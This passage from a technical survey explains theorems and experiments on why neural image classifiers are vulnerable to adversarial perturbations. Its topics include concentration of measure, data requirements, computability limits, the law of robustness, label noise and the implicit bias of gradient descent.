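But concentration can also occur within a small set. Fawzi and colleagues, whose argument Bubeck and colleagues summarise, model images as the output of a smooth function applied to a vector of $d$ random numbers. The vector typically has length $\sqrt d$, and changing it by a fixed length is usually enough to change any classifier's answer, however little space the images occupy. The image then moves by at most that fixed length times the function's Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and colleagues reply that people classify images robustly, so the constant for real images may be too large for the bound to matter.

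Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by enlarging the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They replaced every pixel with a block of $b\times b$ identical pixels and proved that the $\ell_2$ change needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of $b$. Enlarged digits are therefore no harder to classify robustly, but ordinary training produced much more fragile classifiers for them. With adversarial training, the tolerated change doubled whenever the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts, so the extra fragility came from the ordinary training and not from the task.

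Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 pictures of nearly the same dimension. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more fragile, with or without adversarial training, and they attribute this at least partly to the greater complexity of the pictures. The comparison does not rule out a shortage of training data as a cause. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker.

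*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) takes a more direct approach, computing the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between images of different classes in four collections. These include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of a large photograph collection. The table leaves out a few duplicated or very noisy images.

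| Collection | Smallest distance from test to training set | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Yang and colleagues prove that if two classes are at least $2r$ apart, a perfectly accurate classifier can withstand every change smaller than $r$. The classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member, and an image that moves by less than $r$ is still closer to its own class than to any other. Every measured distance between classes is more than twice the attack size, so the theorem applies to these attacks.

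The measurements are weaker evidence than they look, because a collection of random static would almost certainly pass the same test whatever labels it had. Two images of static with as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture would be within 0.212 of each other with a probability of about $10^{-1294}$. Yet static is the case in which the $\ell_2$ concentration bound is strongest. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not the underlying distributions. Their classifier also needs the distance to every possible member of a class, including images that nobody has collected. People's inability to see the changes is still better evidence that stable classification is possible.

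### How much data robustness needs

A robust classifier may exist and still be impossible to identify from the available examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes centred on opposite points $\theta$ and $-\theta$ in $d$ dimensions, where $\theta$ has length about $\sqrt d$. Every coordinate also has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to $d^{1/4}$. One example is enough for a linear classifier with 99% accuracy. To withstand changes of $\epsilon$ per coordinate, a learner needs a number of examples $n$ that satisfies

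$$\frac{c}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}\;\le\;c'$$

for some constants $c$ and $c'$. With fewer examples than the lower limit, every learning algorithm does hardly better than guessing.

The factor $\sqrt d$ can be derived from the linear classifier, whose weights $w$ are the average of the examples after reversing the sign of those from the second class. The noise in each weight is about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, and the score of a typical input is about $d$. An attack can move the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, or roughly $\epsilon\,d^{5/4}/\sqrt n$ while the noise dominates. This shift is smaller than the score once $n$ exceeds about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. For colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt d$ is about 388, so the extra data needed is substantial but far from exponential in $d$.

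Knowledge of the data can remove the need for extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues also studied data whose coordinates are all $+1$ or $-1$. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each coordinate to the nearer of these values undoes small changes, so one example is again enough. Most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or white, and adding a rounding step there greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness.

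On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network fitted the whole training set even under attack. On test images it reached 87% clean accuracy but only 47% robust accuracy. The architecture could evidently represent a network that was stable at the training points, and gradient descent found one, but the stability did not carry over to new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and it stresses the amount of training data.

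Bubeck and colleagues doubt that data are the main obstacle. Suppose the true distribution is one of $N$ candidates, each with its own robust classifier. A learner can test all the classifiers on the same sample and reject the bad ones, so the number of examples it needs grows only with $\log N$. Schmidt and colleagues' problem has essentially $2^d$ candidates, so about $d$ examples are enough, although checking every candidate could take exponential time.

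Many of the extra examples do not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into the ordinary error and a term for how often an allowed perturbation changes the model's answer. A learner can estimate the second term without labels. They report that adding unlabelled images improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

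### Accuracy at every point

The data requirement becomes much larger if the learned function must be accurate at every point and not only near typical inputs. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, assume that the right function is itself a ReLU network, with $d$ inputs, $L$ layers of width at most $3d$, and weights of size at most $c$. To guarantee an error below 1/1024 everywhere on $[0,1]^d$, any algorithm needs at least

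$$2^d\,c^{dL}\,(3d)^{d(L-2)}$$

samples. For $d=15$, $c=2$ and $L=7$, that is about $10^{160}$, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. The bound holds even if the algorithm chooses each sample point after seeing the previous answers. A small average error, by contrast, takes a number of samples that is only polynomial in $d$.

A fairly small network can be zero everywhere except for one narrow spike, which a learner will miss unless it samples there. Stricter limits on the weights reduce the number of samples needed, but that number can still grow exponentially with the input dimension $d$. In a one-dimensional example, Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 points and obtained an average error of 0.0028 and a worst error of 0.19.

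Berner and colleagues see this gap between average and worst error as the source of adversarial examples, but the theorem requires accuracy across the whole cube, which is more than stability requires. A classifier only has to be right near the inputs that occur, which may fill a tiny part of the cube. The hardest cases also involve narrow spikes, where the correct answer itself changes with a small change in the input, so a classifier should not be stable there. They add that knowing something about the correct function can make the problem tractable, for example that it is a polynomial of low degree in one variable.

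### Answers from outside the class

Learning theorists call a learner proper if it must choose from a fixed class of classifiers, and improper if it may return any classifier. Training with a fixed architecture is proper in this sense, because it always returns a network of that architecture. For ordinary accuracy, proper learners can succeed whenever learning is possible. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that for robust accuracy, some problems can be learned only by improper learners.

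Their construction starts with $3m$ inputs whose neighbourhoods do not overlap. Every classifier in the class outputs $+1$ at all of these inputs, but near each of $m$ of them there is a point where it outputs $-1$. No two classifiers share such a point. The data come only from the $2m$ inputs near which one particular classifier has no such point, and the correct label is always $+1$.

A proper learner given $m$ examples cannot determine which of the remaining inputs matter, because all the classifiers give the unperturbed inputs the same labels. For some choice of the data, the classifier it returns has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. An improper learner can answer $+1$ everywhere and make no errors. By combining these classes for all values of $m$, Montasser and colleagues obtain a single class that no proper learner can learn robustly, however much data it has.

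The class is very simple by the usual measure, the VC dimension, which is at most 1 here. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. For every class with a finite VC dimension, some improper learner succeeds, though the number of examples it needs may be exponential in that dimension.

Adversarial training within a fixed architecture is a proper method, so the theorem shows that such a method can fail even when its class contains a perfectly robust classifier. It does not show that this happens for the networks of any ordinary architecture. The remedy is to leave the class, which in practice may only require a larger architecture. A majority vote among several networks usually lies outside their class, but a larger network can compute the whole vote. Using a larger architecture also avoids the limit in the fixed-architecture theorem.

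### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Bubeck and colleagues' main theorem describes a task for which a simple linear classifier is accurate and easy to learn, but fragile. A robust classifier also exists, and a number of examples polynomial in the dimension is enough to identify it. However, a large family of algorithms needs exponentially many steps to find any robust classifier, even one that withstands only very small changes to its input.

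The family consists of statistical query algorithms, which learn about the data only through averages that may be slightly wrong. Bubeck and colleagues count stochastic gradient descent among them, though Berner and colleagues caution that not every gradient method strictly qualifies. The construction is designed to be hard for these algorithms. It starts with Gaussian noise and separates the two classes only within a randomly chosen subspace. Even there, many of the averages match those of Gaussian noise, so an algorithm gets little information about which directions separate the classes.

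A second paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), strengthened the result by proving hardness under a standard cryptographic assumption, not just for statistical-query algorithms. The robust classifier in its task withstands changes about as large as the examples themselves.

As in the striped problem with its tell-tale coordinate, these tasks have a fragile rule that is easy to learn and a robust one that is not. If ordinary images were like this, any efficient learner would probably end up with the fragile rule, and replacing deep learning would not help. But the constructions hide the robust rule about as well as a cipher hides a message, and there is little reason to think that photographs hide objects this way. People recognise objects at a glance, so a fast and fairly robust classifier exists, but this doesn't show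 how hard it is to learn one from examples.

### Inexact inputs

Some problems have solutions that no algorithm can compute. Bastounis and colleagues prove such a result for neural networks, assuming that the algorithm receives inexact inputs. The training data are real numbers with infinitely many digits, and the algorithm can request each number to within $2^{-k}$ for any $k$. It can make any finite number of requests, but it must eventually stop and output an answer. If every approximation so far has been zero, the true number could be zero or a nonzero number too small to detect at the precision requested so far.

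The proof in Bastounis and colleagues' preprint uses the striped problem again, with at least $3P$ training points, where $P$ is still the product of the layer widths, each increased by one. As before, some network of the given size fits all the labels if the tell-tale coordinate $\delta$ is positive, but if $\delta$ is exactly zero, every such network misses at least one label by 1/2 or more. An algorithm that has read only zeros for $\delta$ cannot distinguish the two cases, and no single set of outputs is close to correct in both. For any algorithm, even a randomised one, and any probability $p$ below 1/2, there are training sets on which its outputs are wrong by nearly 1/4 with probability above $p$. Each of these training sets has an approximate minimiser of the loss.

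This shows that some networks provably exist but no algorithm can compute them. It does not show that stable networks are uncomputable, because the network that fits the labels when $\delta$ is positive is the fragile one that relies on $\delta$.

The assumption about inputs also fits ordinary training poorly. A training set on a computer is a finite string of bits that an algorithm can read in full. In an 8-bit image, $\delta$ is either zero or at least 1/255. Bastounis and colleagues defend the model on the grounds that computers store numbers such as 1/3 only approximately, and that a calculation with rounding errors often gives the exact result for slightly different data. The theorem is therefore relevant when a fit depends on differences smaller than the rounding error, but recognising a cat in a photograph should not depend on such differences.

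Limiting numbers to finitely many bits makes training a finite problem, but it can still be very hard. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) show in *Why ReLU?* that, with inputs and weights of limited bit length, even finding the sign of one partial derivative of the loss is probably intractable for deep networks whose activation function is a polynomial of degree 2 or more. The difficulty depends sharply on the activation function, and this result does not cover ReLU networks. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can compute perfect loss-minimising weights for a certain shallow architecture. An algorithm may still be able to approximate the function those weights produce well, because the proof concerns only the weights.

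Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, show that the obstacle can depend on how many digits of accuracy are required. They consider the recovery of an unknown signal from too few measurements, using standard methods that minimise a cost. For any whole number $K$ above 2, they construct a class of problems with three properties:

- No algorithm can compute a network accurate to $K$ digits with probability above 1/2, although such a network exists.
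- An algorithm can reach $K-1$ digits, but it may need arbitrarily many training data.
- An algorithm can reach $K-2$ digits with a limited number of training data.

A small example shows how inexact inputs can cause this. Suppose the task is to minimise $|x_1|+|x_2|$ subject to $a_1x_1+a_2x_2=1$, with $a_1$ and $a_2$ both very close to 1. If $a_1$ is slightly larger, the solution is close to $(1,0)$, and if $a_2$ is slightly larger, it is close to $(0,1)$. An algorithm given only approximations of both numbers may never be able to determine which is larger. Replacing the 1 on the right-hand side with 0.001 makes both solutions a thousand times smaller, so the unavoidable error shrinks by the same factor and affects only later decimal places.

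In numerical tests, Colbrook and colleagues trained two kinds of network on three classes of problems. The errors stayed between 0.26 and 0.30 in one class, near 0.003 in another and at a few millionths in the third. An error of 0.3 would be too large for most applications, but a few millionths would rarely matter. The small example also shows that the objective value can be nearly optimal even when the answer is far from the true minimiser, so the barrier matters most to users who need the minimiser itself.

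Colbrook and colleagues also prove that, under conditions typical of magnetic resonance imaging, an algorithm can compute accurate and stable networks. Their barrier therefore applies only to particular classes of problems.

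## Theorems about network size, random weights and fitting noise

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model that closely fits noisy labels has to be steep unless it has far more parameters than training examples. The extra parameters are therefore needed for a smooth fit, but they don't guarantee one, because a network with more parameters than examples can pass through every data point and still swing wildly in between.

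### The law of robustness

Take $n$ inputs in $d$ dimensions, scaled to have length about 1, with labels between $-1$ and $1$. The labels are noisy, meaning that they vary even for the same input, with average variance $\sigma^2$. With high probability, every model $f$ with $p$ parameters whose mean squared training error is at most $\sigma^2-\epsilon$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\widetilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right),$$

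where $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the Lipschitz constant and $\widetilde\Omega$ hides constants and logarithms. With as many parameters as examples, the bound is of order $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. It falls to order 1 only when $p$ reaches $nd$.

The proof begins with a single function $f$, fixed before anyone draws the data. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure. For some constant $c$ and every function with Lipschitz constant $L$,

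$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)} .$$

A function with a small $L$ is therefore nearly constant across the data. Suppose the labels are coin flips between $1$ and $-1$. The average value of $f$ is at least 1 away from one of the labels, so $f$ equals that label at a random data point with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, ignoring constants. About half of the points have that label, so the chance that $f$ fits all $n$ points is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.

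A model with $p$ parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but rounding each parameter finely leaves only about $e^p$ of them, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The chance that at least one of them fits the data is then at most $e^{\,p-nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

The bound is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are more than 1 apart, so a function can have a smooth bump over each training point that equals the right label there and falls to zero at distance 1. This function needs $n(d+1)$ parameters and is not steep, but it is useless as a predictor because a new random point is usually about 1.4 away from every training point, where the function is zero.

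The law describes how steepness scales with size, but its proven constants are too weak to imply anything about a particular network of ordinary dimensions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives an explicit version of the bound with a factor of $1/512$ in front. For colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with $p=n$, $c=1$ and the most favourable noise, the resulting lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most $388/512\approx0.76$, and the logarithm reduces it further. Any function that takes both values $1$ and $-1$ on a sphere of radius 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, so the bound adds no information about such a function.

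Other assumptions matter too:

- **Noise.** The law covers only models that fit the data better than the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches that level could avoid it.
- **Isoperimetry.** Under a weaker form of concentration, they get a bound of order $n\sqrt d/p$, which would require only $n\sqrt d$ parameters. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a version without the assumption.
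- **Bounded weights.** The parameters may grow only polynomially with $n$ and $d$. Bubeck and Sellke show that networks with three or more layers need this condition. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) takes up the two-layer case, which they left open.

The bound hardly depends on a network's depth if the product of the layers' magnification factors stays polynomial in size. Without this condition, the bound for a network with $D$ layers is $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$, which seems to favour depth over width. Compressing a large trained network into a small one does not avoid the law, since the small network gains at most a logarithmic factor.

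### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who trained networks of different sizes on MNIST to withstand perturbations. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

MNIST has 60,000 training images, so using all 784 pixels as the dimension gives $nd\approx 4.7\times10^7$. But the digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent pixels could. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts a minimum of one to ten million parameters. That is closer to the experiments than the old rule of one parameter per example, but robust accuracy jumped at a fifth of the lowest predicted value. The comparison is also inexact because the law concerns training error and the $\ell_2$ norm, while the experiments measured robust accuracy on test images in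 the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Bubeck and Sellke call the exercise highly speculative.

Their estimate for ImageNet depends even more on the dimension. ImageNet has 14 million images with about 200,000 values each. Assuming an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below that, they predict that robust models need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$. However, they also cite a published estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension, which makes $nd$ only $5.6\times10^8$, a size those networks had already reached. We therefore can't tell from their estimate whether ImageNet models were too small to be robust, though enlarging adversarially trained models has since improved their robust accuracy.

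### A law for classifiers

Rescaling a score changes its Lipschitz constant but not the classifier's answers, so von Berg and colleagues state their law in terms of class stability, $S(f)=\mathbb E[r_f(x)]$, where the average is over the data distribution.

Their Corollary 6 concerns a finite collection $\mathcal F$ of classifiers and defines $p=\log|\mathcal F|$, which they assume is at least $n$. This is less restrictive than it sounds. A network with $P$ parameters stored as 32-bit numbers has at most $2^{32P}$ settings, so $p$ is at most about $22P$. Let $R^*$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier in the collection achieves on the whole distribution, and suppose that $R^*\ge\epsilon$. For large enough $n$, and under mild conditions on the shape of the classifiers' regions, every classifier with a training error of at most $R^*-\epsilon$ has, with high probability,

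$$S(f)\;<\;\max\left\{\frac{3K}{\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\;\sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6K}{\epsilon}}\right\}$$

for an absolute constant $K$.

When $p$ is close to $n$, both terms shrink like $1/\sqrt d$, so a classifier that fits the data this closely has a small average margin in high dimensions. The first term stops shrinking with $d$ only when $p$ is of order $nd$. The condition $R^*\ge\epsilon$ takes the place of noise in the earlier law. It holds if some labels are unpredictable, or if the collection is misspecified, meaning it contains no classifier good enough for the task. The corollary does not apply if the collection contains a perfect classifier.

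For a single isoperimetric distribution with two common labels, isoperimetry by itself also rules out high class stability, whatever the number of parameters. An input's signed distance to the decision boundary has Lipschitz constant 1, so it stays within about $\sqrt{c/d}$ of its average. Because both labels are common, that average must be near zero, so nearly every input is within a few multiples of $\sqrt{c/d}$ of the boundary. The corollary's limit at $p=n$ is of the same order, so in this case the corollary adds little to concentration of measure.

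The law matters more for mixtures, where each class can form its own cluster far from the others. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem covers mixtures, and von Berg and colleagues note that their theorem also extends to mixtures.

Von Berg and colleagues also prove a bound for networks with continuous parameters, using the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. That ratio is only a lower bound on class stability, which could be large even when the ratio is small.

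### What happens when networks get wider

To test the trend, von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers and 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer. Every network had to reach at least 99% training accuracy. They estimated each input's margin by running several $\ell_2$ attacks and recording the smallest successful change, up to 2.

On CIFAR-10, average stability rose with width and then levelled off, as did test accuracy, which stayed around 50%. Convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024 showed a similar rise. On MNIST, the eight-layer networks at first became less stable as they got wider. Longer training increases margins, and the narrow networks had needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99%, while the widest had needed only two. When every network trained for seven passes, stability rose with width across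 the whole range.

These networks were far from both sizes at which the law predicts a change, $p\approx n$ and $p\approx nd$. An eight-layer network of width 2,048 has about 36 million parameters on CIFAR-10, which is over 700 times the number of training images but less than a quarter of $nd$ (154 million). The narrowest eight-layer network to reach 99% had about 25 parameters per image. The experiments therefore support the claim that wider networks are more stable, but they don't test what happens at either size. An attack also gives only an upper bound on the margin, so part of the rise could come from wider networks being harder to attack.

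In a further test on artificial Gaussian data, stability no longer rose with network width when the data were widely spread, and the widest networks became less stable.

Both laws show that size is necessary under their assumptions, but not that it is sufficient. Large networks can still be trained into unstable solutions. Von Berg and colleagues cite Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, who proved that size is enough in one idealised model of training but not in another, where the first layer's random weights never change.

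### Fitting wrong labels

The laws apply to models that fit noise. Large networks often fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well on new data, which is called benign overfitting. But *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) showed that such overfitting can make networks less robust.

Their argument is short. Suppose the data lie in $k$ small balls of radius $\rho$, each with equal probability and containing only one class, and that each training label is flipped with probability $\eta$. A given ball contains no mislabelled training point with probability $(1-\eta/k)^m$, where $m$ is the number of examples. Once

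$$m\;\ge\;\frac{k}{\eta}\log\frac{k}{\delta},$$

every ball contains at least one, with probability at least $1-\delta$. A classifier that fits the data exactly gives the wrong answer at that point, and every other input in the ball is within $2\rho$ of it. With 100 balls, 1% of labels wrong and $\delta=0.01$, about 92,000 examples are enough to make every input vulnerable. Clean accuracy can remain close to 100%, because the classifier may be wrong only at the mislabelled points themselves.

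Sanyal and colleagues trained a network on artificial data made from two MNIST digits and found that it learned the correct labels before the wrong ones. After 20 iterations it fitted the clean data and had few adversarial examples. By iteration 160 it had also fitted the wrong labels and had many more adversarial examples, most of them close to mislabelled points. This supports early stopping as a remedy for the part of the instability that comes from noise.

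Adversarial training also avoids fitting some of the noise. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, and ordinary training fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 training labels, 994 of which were random. But randomly labelling 15% of 60,000 images would have made about 8,100 labels wrong, so the network still fitted most of the errors. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also failed to fit unusual images with correct labels, which helps to explain its lower accuracy on unaltered images.

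Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption of neat balls. Let $\mathcal C$ be any bounded, closed region that contains a share $\mu(\mathcal C)$ of the data, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover it. Every classifier that fits

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{8N}{\mu(\mathcal C)\,\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

noisy examples exactly is then vulnerable, with probability at least $1-\delta$, on at least a quarter of that share under changes of size $\rho$.

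The difficulty is the size of $N$. Covering the cube of possible MNIST images at $\rho=0.2$ would take more than $10^{500}$ balls, yet label noise visibly harms robustness with 50,000 training images. Paleka and Sanyal prove that no general theorem can close this gap. On a high-dimensional sphere, some classifiers fit $1.01^d$ noisy examples exactly and remain robust almost everywhere, because the examples are so far apart that each wrong label need only affect a small region around it. Real networks must therefore spread the effect of a wrong label much further than fitting it requires, which points to the architecture or the implicit bias of training as the cause.

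Randomly flipped labels do nearly as much harm as the worst flips an attacker could choose, but in Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, human labellers' mistakes did less damage than random flips at the same rate. Hao and Zhang (2024) proved in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that benign overfitting of noise can greatly increase adversarial risk even when the true function is robust.

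Sanyal and colleagues also found that removing wrong labels isn't enough to make a network robust. They blame part of the remaining fragility on decision boundaries that are too simple. In one test, they trained a network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then added up its scores within each broader category. This network was more robust at every attack size than one trained directly on the broader categories.

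### Fragility without noise

In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) study a linear model in which all labels are correct. Every training input has the same value, $\sqrt\gamma$, in its useful coordinate, and a long vector of irrelevant features with squared length $d$. These vectors are at right angles to one another. The label is always 1 in training, but on test inputs it varies with the useful coordinate and has a standard deviation of 1.

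Linear gradient methods that start from zero build their weights by adding up multiples of the training inputs, so they cannot pick up the useful coordinate without some of the irrelevant features. Let $r$ be the fraction of the correct weight that the predictor puts on the useful coordinate. The irrelevant part of its weights then has a length of at least

$$\|v\|_2\;\ge\;\frac{|r|\sqrt d}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

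On a random test input, the irrelevant features' contributions mostly cancel and add only $\|v\|_2^2$ to the average squared error. But an attacker who changes these features by a typical amount $\delta$ per coordinate can align the changes with $v$ and move the output by $\delta\sqrt d\,\|v\|_2$.

The table works this out for $\gamma=100$, $d=50{,}000$, $n=50$ and $\delta=0.1$. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1 in both error columns.

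| Predictor | Training error | Test error | Largest change under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the training data exactly | 0 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Has the lowest test error | 81 | 0.09 | 6.4 |

Ranade and Sahai call the second row benign misfitting. Its predictor does well on new data only because it badly overshoots the training labels. It is also ten times as sensitive as the exact fit, mainly because the exact fit hardly uses the useful coordinate. So avoiding an exact fit to the training data helps against wrong labels but does not make a model stable in general.

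More data helps here. With the correct weight on the useful coordinate, 500 examples are enough for a test error of 0.01, but keeping the change under attack below 0.5 requires 10,000. The model is linear and uses squared error, so these numbers do not transfer to deep networks, but they show that robustness can require far more data than accuracy on clean inputs, even when every label is correct.

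### Networks with random weights

Networks are fragile before training begins. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons,

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\max(w_j\cdot x,0),$$

where each $a_j$ is $1$ or $-1$ at random, the entries of each $w_j$ are standard Gaussian numbers, and $x$ has length 1. About half of the neurons are active at $x$. The score $f(x)$ has a typical size of $\sqrt{1/2}$, while its gradient, the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors with random signs, has a length of about $\sqrt{d/2}$. Moving against the gradient therefore brings the score to zero after a distance of about

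$$\frac{\sqrt{1/2}}{\sqrt{d/2}}=\frac1{\sqrt d}.$$

Such a short step switches only a small share of the neurons on or off, so the gradient hardly changes along it. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the step is about 0.26% of the length of the image vector. The width $m$ cancels out, so a wider random network is no more stable.

Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a result of this kind for deeper networks whose layers narrow rapidly. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough for two-layer networks. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any constant depth, provided no layer is exponentially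 wider than another. They found that the narrowest layers determine how sensitive the network is. Some limit on depth is necessary because a very deep random network can compute a nearly constant function, so its answer may not flip.

When data are spread evenly over a sphere, a typical point lies about $1/\sqrt d$ from even a flat boundary through the centre, so this distance is not unusually small. But the calculation applies to any fixed input, including a photograph in a tight cluster far from the other classes, for which a much larger margin is possible.

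Training can change both the score and the length of its gradient. In a random network, the score is so small compared with the gradient's length because the gradient is nearly at right angles to the input. A linear score whose weights point along the input would withstand changes up to the input's full length, $\sqrt d$ times as large as those a random network withstands. The theorems about random weights therefore describe where gradient descent starts, and how far it moves towards a stable solution depends on its implicit bias.

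## Theorems about what gradient descent selects

A network keeps changing after it classifies every training example correctly, because the usual losses never reach zero. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is $\log(1+e^{-q})$ for each example, where $q=y\,\Phi(x)$ is the score $\Phi(x)$ times the label $y$, either $1$ or $-1$. Raising $q$ always lowers the loss, and many different networks can raise $q$ without limit. Gradient descent favors some of these networks over others, a tendency called its implicit bias. For some simple problems, mathematicians have proved that gradient descent approaches a fragile network even though a stable network with the same architecture exists.

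### From the loss to a margin

Take a network with one hidden layer,

$$\Phi(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(w_j\cdot x+b_j,\,0).$$

If the biases start at zero, doubling every weight multiplies every score by four, and the effect is similar in the general case. This leaves every classification unchanged but lowers the loss if the network already classifies the training examples correctly. The parameters therefore grow without bound, and the classifier depends only on the direction in which the parameter vector $\theta$ grows.

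The examples that the network fits with the least confidence determine this direction. An example's pull on the parameters shrinks like $e^{-q}$, so one with $q=10$ pulls about 150 times as hard as one with $q=15$. Late in training, almost all the pull comes from the examples with the smallest $q$.

Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, turned this observation into a theorem, which Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, used to study stability. It concerns gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is right, the direction of $\theta$ converges to that of a stationary point of the problem

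$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\Phi(x_i;\theta)\ge1\ \text{ for every } i .$$

A stationary point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Besides the constraints, these require

$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(x_i;\theta),\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,\qquad \lambda_i=0\ \text{ unless } y_i\,\Phi(x_i;\theta)=1 .$$

At a KKT point, the parameters are a weighted sum of gradients at the examples the network classifies least confidently. A KKT point need not be the best solution, or even a local optimum.

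The problem is to find the smallest parameters that give every example a score of at least 1, which means a large parameter-space margin. For a linear classifier $w\cdot x$, this also gives the largest input margin. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|_2$, which is at least $1/\|w\|_2$, so a smaller $w$ guarantees a greater distance. In a network with a hidden layer, the smallest parameters need not give the largest input margin.

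### Two networks that fit the same data

Vardi and colleagues show the difference with $d$ training inputs in $d$ dimensions. Input $i$ equals $\sqrt d$ in coordinate $i$ and zero elsewhere. Half the inputs have label $1$ and the other half $-1$. Two networks fit this data. Each has one neuron per input, and the neuron's output weight $v_j$ equals that input's label.

| | Network with biases | Network without biases |
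|---|---|---|
| Weights of neuron $j$ | $2x_j/d$ | $x_j/d$ |
| Bias | $-1$ | $0$ |
| Score at the training inputs | $1$ or $-1$ | $1$ or $-1$ |
| Sum of squared parameters | $2d+4$ | $d+1$ |
| Change that flips the answer | at least $\sqrt d/2$ | at most $2\sqrt2$ |

For $d=10{,}000$, the inputs have length 100. No change shorter than 50 flips the answer of the network with biases, while a change of length 2.8 flips the other network's answer.

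The biases keep each neuron off until an input moves far enough towards that neuron's training example, so a small change can affect only the one neuron that is already on. Without biases, every training input lies exactly at the threshold of every neuron except its own. An attacker can then push an input slightly towards all the examples of the opposite class at once and switch on $d/2$ neurons, half of the network. Each contributes only $4/d$, but together they move the score by 2, from $1$ to $-1$.

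The fragile network has smaller parameters than the stable one, so it is a better solution to the margin problem. This doesn't yet prove that gradient flow ends up at a fragile network, because neither network has to be a KKT point.

### One perturbation for the whole training set

The main theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers every KKT point. It takes $m$ training inputs of length $\sqrt d$, with no inner product between two of them larger than $p$ in size, and requires

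$$m\;\le\;\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)} .$$

Let $c$ be the share of examples in the smaller class. Then a single vector $z$, a positive multiple of $\sum_i y_ix_i$, flips the network's answer on every training example. The attacker subtracts $z$ from inputs with label $1$ and adds it to inputs with label $-1$. The length of $z$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d/m}/c$.

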